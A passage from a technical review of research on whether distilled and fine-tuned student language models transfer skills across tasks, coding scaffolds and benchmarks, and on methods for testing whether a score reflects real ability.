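- *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a model on visual games. Across groups of tests that included mathematics and geometry, reinforcement learning improved its performance by 12.3% overall, while SFT on the same games lowered it by 1.9%. SFT on the game Snake lowered its mathematical reasoning by 9.7%.
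- *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports an average gain of 8.2% in mathematics, concentrated on problems of middling difficulty. The easiest and hardest problems showed no gain or a slight loss.

Transfer was less consistent between other kinds of task. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles helped with mathematics but not with programming. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. These results are evidence that reasoning habits can transfer between puzzles and mathematics. But a program can check the answers to all of these tests, so the results don't show that the same habits would improve open-ended work, such as a page written for a finance director.

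### Had the models already seen the tests?

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and Qwen2.5 may have seen some of the mathematics problems in pretraining. If so, gains from almost any training that gets the model to answer properly could look like transfer to mathematics.

Yin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 with mathematics RLVR and to 35.1 with chat training, which supports the finding that training with a checker does little to improve open-ended answers. Its MATH-500 score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8 in every run. This only weakly supports the finding that chat training matches mathematics RLVR in mathematics, because neither raised the score much. Llama had already received instruction training, which may have left it less to learn.

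The 2026 AIME took place after Qwen3's release, so Qwen3 could not have seen its problems in pretraining. The trained copies still did better than the untrained model with only a few tries. But with 32 tries, the untrained model solved 11 of the 30 problems, the copy trained on mathematics with a checker solved 9, and the copy trained on chat solved 8. The differences are small, but they suggest that training mainly made existing ability more reliable. Exact copies of test problems in the training data are also unlikely to explain why training on games raised scores on Reasoning Gym, because a program generates that benchmark's problems.

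### Steps that recur and that the student lacks

*Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026) passed procedures from a teacher to a student without training, which makes it easier to see what helped. Claude Opus 4.5 solved practice problems and wrote short notes on its methods, each with a line stating when to use it. Given a new problem, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read those lines, chose the notes that seemed relevant, and answered with their full text in view.

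| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku with notes | Opus alone | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pieces of cut shapes | 58.7 | 70.7 | 82.0 | 0.52 |
| Matching columns between tables | 49.8 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 0.59 |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 67.6 | 66.6 | 91.6 | −0.04 |
| Competition mathematics | 55.9 | 55.2 | 94.5 | −0.02 |

According to Ozdayi and Wadhwa, the notes help only if they describe a step that applies to many problems and that the student does not already take. With notes on shapes, Haiku traced the boundary of each piece in 46% of answers, up from 23%. With notes on tables, the number of column matches it found per problem rose from 2.2 to 3.2, which is the number in the correct answers. The size of the teacher's lead did not predict whether the notes would help.

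The most popular note on word groups was to look for a hidden word that the others share, but Haiku already did that in 87% of its answers. The mathematics notes described techniques that were new to Haiku but too specialised, and Haiku chose none of them in 75% of attempts.

Training may help more broadly when it teaches something that many tasks require and the student does not already do. In the invoice week, checking that a policy is current before applying it meets both conditions, because much office work requires this step and the student skips it. One supplier's discount rate is new to the student but rarely comes up again. Neat formatting is useful everywhere, but the student already does it. If this hypothesis is right, a modest number of traces that demonstrate the policy check should help on many tasks, and thousands more mathematics solutions should not.

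The evidence for this is thin. Ozdayi and Wadhwa worked out the conditions after seeing results on four tasks, with 119 single-question test problems in total. Notes also differ from training, because a student with notes can read the advice as it answers, whereas a trained student has to use the step without a reminder. InternLM's small gain from Countdown suggests that the student must also know enough about the subject to use the step.

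Researchers could test the hypothesis by labelling the steps in a teacher's traces and counting how often each one comes up in the target work and how often the student already takes it. They could then train one copy of the student on traces rich in steps that are common in the target work but that the student often misses, train another on the same number of randomly chosen traces, and compare the two on tasks that appear in neither set. Taste would be harder to test this way, because knowing what a finance director wants to read may not be a step that anyone can label.

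## Transfer between coding tasks and agent software

Transfer is easier to study in software than in office work because researchers can change one feature of a coding task and keep the rest. For example, they can keep the repository and change what the model has to write, or keep the task and change the scaffold. The results seem to conflict. In some studies, a small change eliminated much of the students' gains, while in another, a model improved on all six benchmarks.

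### What an agent's trace teaches

A software agent works in a loop. It writes its reasoning and an action, then the scaffold carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a typical order of work: find the relevant files, read them, edit, run the tests and revise. The trace records the reasoning, actions and observations, but developers usually leave the observations out of the SFT loss because the student never has to write them.

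Suppose a program crashes when a form has no date. The teacher's trace contains the insight that the date can be missing, which would help in any scaffold. It also contains the exact syntax for opening a file, which works only if the scaffold has the same tool. Habits such as how much to read before editing, or when to submit, depend partly on the scaffold. The loss applies to all of this text, and the student gets far more practice with the syntax than with the insight. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft Research and two universities collected 107,185 traces that average 47.5 turns. That is about 5 million turns, each with a tool call, whereas the insight may appear only once in a trace.

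Scaffolds differ a lot in what they require of the model. OpenHands, which many open projects use to collect traces, offers a full set of tools. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase. The mini-swe-agent scaffold is about 100 lines long and lets the model run only shell commands. Each scaffold has a parser that turns the model's text into an action, and if the parser can't read the text, the scaffold takes no action.

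### The same repository with a different task

Django, a Python web framework, supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that has become better at fixing Django bugs should also be better at other work on Django's code. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, using seven public models that other developers had tuned for repository bug fixing. They built three tests from 359 Django methods: writing a method from its description, completing a half-written method, and repairing a broken one using the error report. They also included 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. The models answered each task in a single response, without a scaffold.

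The table shows the change in points from each model's untuned version. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from the original developers' reports.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-SWE (32B) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
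| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, even though their training consisted of fixing bugs.

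SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM account for most of the losses, and both sometimes ignored the instructions about how to answer. The other five models gained 26 points on average on SWE-bench Verified and lost about 1.6 points on the Django tests. Each model had one attempt per task, so a loss that small could be noise. I read the main result as a lack of transfer, with serious harm in two cases.

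Shibaev and colleagues also tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 3,180 Django examples, training a separate version of each model for each of the three tasks. Every version improved on the task it was trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. The 7B version trained to complete methods dropped from 52.9% to 19.8% at writing them from a description, largely because it had overfitted to the output format.

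### The same task with and without a scaffold

Some of the 26-point gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from learning to operate a scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues gave four models the method-writing task again, this time inside the SWE-agent scaffold. Each model had to find and read the file itself and finish within ten steps.

| Model | In the scaffold | Without a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, untuned | 0.0 | 52.9 |
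| 7B, tuned | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| 32B, untuned | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| 32B, tuned | 39.6 | 66.6 |

The untuned 32B model could write 64% of the methods when it was given the file, but only 9% when it had to work through the scaffold. Tuning raised the success rate with the scaffold by 31 points, but the rate with the file provided by only 2.5. So a model can improve a lot as an agent without becoming much better at writing code. This helps anyone who uses the scaffold, and finding the right file is part of a programmer's job, but the gain is much narrower than a general improvement in coding.

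Ten steps is a tight limit. With 75 steps, the tuned 32B model reached 63.5%, close to its score without a scaffold. The untuned model was not tested with 75 steps, so we don't know how much of its deficit came from needing more than ten.

### The same task in a different scaffold

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed the scaffold. They built software that connects any model to an unmodified scaffold, then tested four tuned models and the two models those were tuned from on SWE-bench Verified.

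| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Every tuned model scored lower on at least one scaffold it had not trained with than on OpenHands. The largest drops ranged from 28 to 44 points. However, the tuned models' OpenHands scores all come from published reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests themselves, so differences in setup could explain part of the drop.

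"Lost ground" means that a tuned model scored lower than it did under OpenHands. Outside OpenHands, the tuned models still beat the untuned model in the same scaffold in 11 of 12 cases. Their average lead was 24 points under OpenHands and 14 elsewhere, so a little over half of the gain carried over.

The untuned models' scores vary by fewer points between scaffolds, which Thangarajah and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning creates the dependence on a scaffold. But the untuned models also score lower, so they have fewer points to lose. The untuned Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any of the three models tuned from it lost.

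### Failing at the format or at the task

SWE-Lego's 8.4% under OpenCode is the only case where a tuned model did worse than its untuned version. OpenCode's parser could not read its tool calls, and most of its runs contained no usable action at all. We can write the score as

score = f × s,

where f is the share of runs in which the scaffold can read the model's actions and s is the success rate in those runs. If SWE-Lego could solve 44% of the tasks once OpenCode understood it, as it did under Claude Code, a score of 8.4% would mean that f is about 0.19. This is only an illustration, since nobody measured s under OpenCode. A few lines of code to translate the tool calls might recover most of the loss, and more training in debugging would recover almost none of it.

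A model can also fail because of mismatched settings. SERA and Nex-N1 were trained with a 32,768-token limit, which conflicted with a limit built into Claude Code, so their requests failed at first. The scores in the table were measured after Thangarajah and colleagues worked around this conflict.

Formatting explains only part of the decline. Shibaev and colleagues examined the Django answers that were right before tuning and wrong after it. They found that 47% failed because the test software could not read or run them, often because the model wrapped its code in markup meant for an agent scaffold. The other 53% contained real mistakes, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result. Model size also mattered. SWE-agent-LM-7B put agent markup around its methods, while SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on the same kind of data, mostly kept the two formats separate.

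Habits are harder to classify than syntax, but Thangarajah and colleagues think the most important ones concern planning, such as how to divide up the work and when to stop exploring. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B fix bugs under Claude Code, and it solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing its plan, so the plan may have included a diagnosis of the bug. The experiment shows that a good plan helps, but not that unfamiliar planning habits cause the losses when a model moves between scaffolds.

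They then trained the same model on 576 successful traces that GLM-4.7 had produced in Claude Code. Without a separate planning step at test time, the model's score rose by 10.0 points under Claude Code, 3.8 under mini-swe-agent and 1.6 under OpenCode. With 500 tasks, the two smaller gains could be noise. Training on only the planning turns, in which the agent reads code but changes nothing, raised the Claude Code score by 11.0 points, so much of the benefit may have come from learning how to explore a repository in Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of planning from that of tool formats.

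### Imitation and reinforcement in machine-learning work

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on longer tasks, in which an agent builds a prediction model for a data-science competition. Testing one piece of code on such a task takes over three minutes on average, which makes reinforcement learning very slow. The researchers therefore generated 848 artificial tasks with tiny datasets, on which code ran in about 14 seconds, and trained Qwen3 models on them with reinforcement learning. They trained other copies of the models by SFT on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces for 60 real tasks.

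The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model on 62 other competitions, in two scaffolds that it had not used during reinforcement learning. A submission is valid if the competition's software can score it. The rank score compares the agent with human competitors.

| Model | MLE-Agent: valid | MLE-Agent: rank score | AIDE: valid | AIDE: rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 71.0% | 29.1 | 59.7% | 26.0 |
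| SFT | 17.7% | 7.3 | 66.1% | 28.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 38.6 | 77.4% | 28.7 |

The SFT model did far worse than the untuned model in MLE-Agent, where it made few valid submissions. If invalid submissions count as zero, dividing the rank score by the share of valid submissions gives the average score of the valid ones, which is 41 for both models. The SFT model's valid submissions were therefore about as good as the untuned model's, though they may have come from easier competitions. In AIDE, the SFT model did slightly better than the untuned one.

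This study also allows a rare comparison between a student and its teacher, Claude, in a familiar and an unfamiliar scaffold. In the familiar one, which was used for the reinforcement learning, the untuned model won three medals across 22 competitions, the SFT student won five and Claude won seven, for a recovery ratio of 0.5. In the unfamiliar one, MLE-Agent, Claude's rank score was 54.1 and the ratio was −0.87. The two ratios are based on different competitions and measures, and the first depends on a difference of two medals. Still, a developer who tested only in the first scaffold would have thought the training was going well.

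Reinforcement learning had several advantages in this comparison. It used 14 times as many tasks, and 30% of its reward was for producing a valid output file, which the SFT model failed to do. The SFT model was also trained to imitate text from another model, which can make a student worse even at tasks it could already do. So we can't tell from this study how much of the difference comes from the training method itself.

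### Reinforcement learning that carried over

In October 2026 the data company Surge AI reported much broader gains. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written. In 1,000 of them, the agent had to change a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something on a command line. The reward was

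R = G × (new checks passed / all new checks),

where G is 1 if everything that worked before still works and 0 otherwise. A model that passes three of 12 new checks gets 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature gets nothing. With partial credit, the model can learn even from a batch of failed attempts.

Training used a simple loop much like mini-swe-agent's. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if training had no effect.

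| Benchmark | Scaffold | Solved before | Solved after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 (new) | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
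| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code (new) | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

All six scores rose. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the six scores cover only five independent sets of tasks. The pooled improvement across those five is significant (p < 0.001). It is also significant across the three sets that came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks (p = 0.004).

The evidence for transfer between scaffolds is weaker. Only two benchmarks used an unfamiliar scaffold. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete systems and can take hours, the gain was four tasks, which is not significant by itself. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score from before training comes from another organisation's tests, although a second organisation got nearly the same score. The trained model ran only once on each benchmark.

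Before this training, Kimi K2.7 Code was already close to succeeding on many tasks. In Surge AI's own run of that model on DeepSWE, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. One task listed 20 requirements, and the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to finish work properly by checking every requirement and testing its own assumptions. They looked mainly at tasks that only the trained model had solved, so they would have been less likely to notice habits that got worse.

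### Mixing teachers, scaffolds and tasks

If students pick up habits specific to one scaffold, training with several might help. Orchard's traces come from two teachers, two collections of tasks and two scaffolds, but only 11% of the traces use OpenHands, and the rest use mini-swe-agent. Peng and colleagues also removed traces with calls to tools that the scaffold did not define, a mistake that one of the teachers, Qwen3.5-397B, sometimes made. A 30-billion-parameter student scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Verified under mini-swe-agent after SFT and 67.5% after reinforcement learning.

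Peng and colleagues also trained an assistant for email, calendars and similar work on about 200 artificial tasks. It solved 59.6% of its test tasks at least once in three tries, and 73.9% when they moved it to a more capable scaffold called ZeroClaw. Its skills still worked in the new scaffold, but the better scaffold might have helped an untrained model just as much.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) makes a similar case for variety. It reports that the model's performance holds up well across scaffolds on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and links this to the range of tools and formats in the training data. But the model did worse on MaxxBench's slightly changed versions of the DeepSWE tasks. Varied training data also did not ensure transfer for Nex-N1, which trained on traces in many formats. It matched its OpenHands score under Claude Code, but scored only 26.2% under OpenCode and 15.6% under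 mini-swe-agent.

Broader training data may help more than extra scaffolds. *daVinci-Dev* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 46 billion tokens of past code changes and agent runs. The model's score rose from 58% to 81% on HumanEval and from 12% to 21% on DS-1000, a test of data-science code. But the model had only been pretrained beforehand, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer.

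### Why the results differ

| Study | Starting model | Training | What changed in the test | Compared with untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shibaev and colleagues | Mostly Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 32B | Mostly SFT on bug-fixing traces | Task, and no scaffold | Worse in 18 of 28 |
| Thangarajah and colleagues | Qwen3, 30B and 32B | Four developers' own recipes | Scaffold | Better in 11 of 12 |
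| Zhou and colleagues, SFT | Qwen3, 14B and 30B | Claude's traces, 60 tasks | Scaffold and competitions | Worse in 3 of 4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement | Qwen3, 14B and 30B | 848 artificial tasks | Scaffold and competitions | Better in 4 of 4 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code, 1T | Reinforcement, 1,700 tasks | Tasks, sometimes scaffold | Better in 6 of 6 |

The conflict is partly due to different baselines. Thangarajah and colleagues' main result compares a tuned model with itself in another scaffold, whereas Mehta and colleagues compare tuned and untuned models in the same scaffold. By the second measure, both studies found gains in nearly every test. Both also kept the model working as an agent. The poor results in the Django study came from asking agents to answer in one go, a large change that Mehta and colleagues never tested.

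The training method could explain much of what remains. DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven bug-fixing models with more gains than losses, and the only one trained by reinforcement learning. That agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results and with the usual pattern in mathematics, where reinforcement learning changes a model less. But DeepSWE-Preview started from Qwen3-32B, while the other six started from Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen3-32B scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified before tuning, compared with 7% or less for the other base models, so DeepSWE-Preview probably had less to learn about working in a scaffold.

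The same problem affects the comparison with Kimi K2.7 Code, which could already solve 60% of SWE-Bench Pro, so reinforcement learning could target the last missing requirement. A 7B model that solves 2% of SWE-bench Verified has to learn the scaffold first, and that may account for nearly all of its improvement. Kimi also differs from the Qwen models in size, training tasks and reward. No study here trains copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, while also varying the number of scaffolds, so we can't yet say which of these differences matters most.

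I suspect the starting model's strength matters at least as much as the method, since the two SWE-agent-LM models had similar training data and only the small one's performance collapsed. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of models, and formatting problems accounted for most of the small model's decline.

All of these benchmarks grade code or predictions with a program, which leaves out much of what makes the work useful. Limited evidence suggests that good working habits can also transfer between less similar kinds of tasks. Mehta and colleagues report that their group had earlier trained a model on long office tasks with no software engineering, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. None of these studies tested transfer from code to office work, which would be the useful direction for a student that does well on code and badly on office work.

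## Testing whether the student has the ability or only the score

A benchmark score is evidence of an ability only if models need that ability to score well. A score's construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well it supports the claims people base on it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024 for *Measuring what Matters*. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

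Shibaev and colleagues list several possible explanations for a high score on SWE-bench Verified: general software skill, skill at this family of tasks only, tuning to the benchmark's format or scaffold, leaked tasks, or any mixture of these. Researchers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, so they need other tests.

Before running the tests, researchers should write down a precise claim and how large a gap between student and teacher would refute it. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that a failed test measured something else. "The student is as good as its teacher at mathematics" is too vague, because it could be defended after almost any result. A more precise claim is "The student solves competition problems as often as its teacher, even when the problems are new, take more steps or come inside a long document", which is refuted if the student falls clearly behind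 on any of these kinds of problem.

### Testing the teacher and the untrained student too

A harder test lowers every model's score, so a drop in the student's score alone is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If the student does lack it, its score should drop more than the teacher's. The scores in this table are invented.

| Questions | Untrained student | Student | Teacher | Student's drop | Teacher's drop | Recovery ratio |
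|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 88 | 90 | – | – | 0.96 |
| Harder | 22 | 67 | 70 | 21 | 20 | 0.94 |
| Altered structure | 35 | 60 | 84 | 28 | 6 | 0.51 |

The student loses many points on both new sets. The teacher loses almost as many on the harder questions, so the student has kept up with it there, but the teacher loses only 6 points on the altered questions. Distillation raised the student's score by 48 points on the original questions and 25 on the altered ones, so about half of the gain carried over. We need the untrained student's scores to calculate this.

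A student's score can drop more than its teacher's on harder questions even if the student has no special weakness. If the teacher starts at 99% and the student at 97%, the item-response model predicts that harder questions will widen the gap. To see how large a drop to expect, researchers could also test another model that starts at 97% but learned from neither the teacher nor the benchmark.

The winner's curse can also make the student's score drop more than the teacher's, if the student's developer chose its checkpoint by benchmark score and the teacher wasn't chosen that way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) find the same effect in model leaderboards.

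### Fresh and private questions

The simplest test replaces the questions and keeps their subject, difficulty and format. If the student drops more than the teacher, its developers may have trained on the old questions or tuned towards them. In an early example from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, as Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

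New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. Researchers can compare the difficulty of the two sets using models that finished training before either set existed. If those models also score lower on the new set, it is harder.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* tests a student, before and after distillation, and its teacher on 201 competition problems that the student had not trained on. The untrained student solved 17.4%, the distilled student 23.9% and the teacher 43.8%, for a recovery ratio of 0.25. This ratio may overstate how much mathematics the student learned from its teacher. Another copy of the student gained 2 points, or four problems, after learning from a teacher of recent facts, even though that teacher was worse at mathematics than the untrained student.

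Developers can't easily train on private questions because they are unpublished. Ideally, a private test would differ from a public one only in being secret. CAISI's private tests also involved a different kind of work and did not pair students with known teachers, so we can't tell from them whether a student's score drops more than its teacher's.

### New wording, numbers and structure

Researchers can also change a problem's wording, names or numbers without changing how it is solved. If the student's score drops more than its teacher's, the student probably relies on how the problems look. Two models scored lower on the slightly changed tasks in MaxxBench, but there was no teacher to compare them with.

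Changing a problem slightly can make it harder by accident. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, because competitors can't use calculators. With larger numbers, a student model could choose the right method and still get the arithmetic wrong. Giving every model a calculator would remove this difficulty.

Prompt wording can also favour one model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Any model could come first, even the one that normally came last, if it got the instructions that suited it best and its rivals did not. Researchers should therefore try several wordings and give every model the same ones.

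Distillation doesn't always make a student more fragile. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well models check altered mathematics solutions. Distilling a teacher's explanations into a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model raised its accuracy at judging steps from 54% to 77%, and at locating errors from 24% to 59%. The same method worked poorly for Qwen3-14B. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes distillation as a way to pass on part of a teacher's robustness, for example by including altered inputs in the training. But once developers train a student on altered problems, a test with the same kind of alteration no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar changes.

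A more demanding test keeps the facts the same but changes how the steps are combined. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* does this with invented arithmetic, in which random tables turn each pair of digits into another digit. The untrained student knew 20 of these tables and could apply them in a chain, such as ((a∘b)∘c)∘d, but it almost always failed when it had to work out separate branches and combine them, as in (a∘b)∘(c∘d). After distillation from teachers that could handle branches, students solved 79% of problems whose arrangement neither they nor the teacher had practised, and only slightly more, 81%, when the teacher alone had practised the arrangement. Students that learned from an unchanged copy of themselves solved 0.7%. So the students taught by the branch-capable teachers had learned a general way to handle branches.

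In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss on longer problems. They trained a small model from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations and made two copies of it. One became the teacher after reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the other was the student. The recovery ratio was 0.93 to 0.96 on problems with 11 to 14 operations but 0.76 to 0.86 on problems with 15 to 17.

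In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B as teacher. The student reached 99% of the teacher's score on GSM8K and MATH-500. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in a related experiment Qwen3-8B already scored 83% on GSM8K before training. On three harder sets of competition problems, the student scored 3 points lower than before training, although the teacher generally did better on them than the untrained student.

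Narrow coverage seems to have caused much of the loss. When a tenth of the training problems came from a broader collection, the student beat its untrained version on all five benchmarks. But that experiment counted an AIME problem as solved if any of eight tries succeeded, so its AIME scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

### New formats and combined skills

Changing the answer format or the scaffold changes how the model must present its answer or act, but keeps the problem the same. A lower score may mean only that the software can't read the output, as happened with SWE-Lego under OpenCode. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required format separately and allowing retries, to distinguish formatting mistakes from wrong answers. If the student's score still drops more than its teacher's with these checks in place, its working habits may depend on the original format or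 scaffold.

A student can also have two skills but fail to use them together. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in pairs of skills, using suitable teachers, and tested it on tasks that required both. On tests of the separate skills, the students reached about 96% of their teachers' scores. The table shows the scores on the combined tasks, with the teacher's score for mathematics in long texts calculated from the reported gap.

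| Combined task | Before | After | Best teacher | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs as an agent | 6.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics in long texts | 53.1 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 0.10 |
| Questions about long code | 44 | 44 | 58 | 0 |

On questions about long code, the student did no better than before training, although it had improved on every test of the separate skills. All the reported scores on this test are even numbers, so it probably has 50 questions, and the best teacher would lead by only seven questions. A combined task may also require a third skill that the separate tests don't measure, such as deciding which part of a document matters. In that case, the student could be good at combining skills and still fail.

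### Giving every model the same practice

A model can do well on a test only because its developers gave it more practice at that kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed removing this advantage by training every model on the same relevant examples before testing it, a method now called train-before-test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied it to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. Each model trained on up to 50,000 examples, going through them five times.

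Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of pairs before practice and 88% after. They left out six benchmarks on which practice gave odd results, such as failing to help many of the models, so the method may work less well in general.

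Researchers could test a distilled student by giving the same practice to the student, its teacher and an undistilled copy of the student. If the undistilled copy catches up with the distilled student, distillation mainly made the student familiar with the task. If the distilled student still trails its teacher on realistic tasks, unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that had received further training in mathematics. Every model was given reinforcement learning on one solved problem, then on the test questions, where it was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models led the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, but the student that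 DeepSeek had distilled from R1 kept a consistent advantage. This suggests that many of the other training recipes may have added little reasoning ability, while distillation from a strong teacher added something that the reinforcement learning did not.

Wang and Heckel trained the models on test questions, but the reward for agreement used no answer key, and the models did about as well on questions left out of training. A bigger concern is that Qwen2.5 may have seen the questions in pretraining, which would make it easier for the base model to catch up.

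The choice of practice examples can change the result considerably. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a smaller model on 1,000 examples from different collections, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16%. Outsiders also usually can't retrain a closed teacher freely, and thousands of practice examples are seldom available for office work. Even where the method works, it measures what a model could do after preparation, and a company may care more about what it does without any.

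Train-before-test could also change how developers compete. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, it leads to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. With ordinary benchmarks, some developer can always gain by changing strategy.

### Giving the student more tries

When a student fails a task, more tries can help show whether it lacks the ability or uses it unreliably. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. For a question that a model solves with probability p on each try,

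pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. A student that succeeds 2% of the time will usually fail a single try, but it has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100. If it fails 256 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 1.2%, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to argue that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities while distillation can add new ones. Kim and colleagues found that distillation doesn't always add new abilities. With 256 tries at each AIME 2025 problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 56.7% of them, and the student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved 70.0%. Kim and colleagues trained another student only on a teacher's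 solutions to problems that the Qwen model could already sometimes solve. This student beat the Qwen model when each had a few tries but lost its lead when each had many.

The researchers conclude that distillation extends what a student can do only when it adds new knowledge. But DeepSeek's student trained on about 800,000 responses and theirs on at most 30,000, so the amount of training data could also explain the difference.

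*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight student-teacher pairs. Distillation improved the single-try score in all eight. At the largest number of tries tested, which ranged from 128 to 1,024, five students still scored higher than before distillation, but three of the four mathematics students scored 2.5 to 7.9 points lower.

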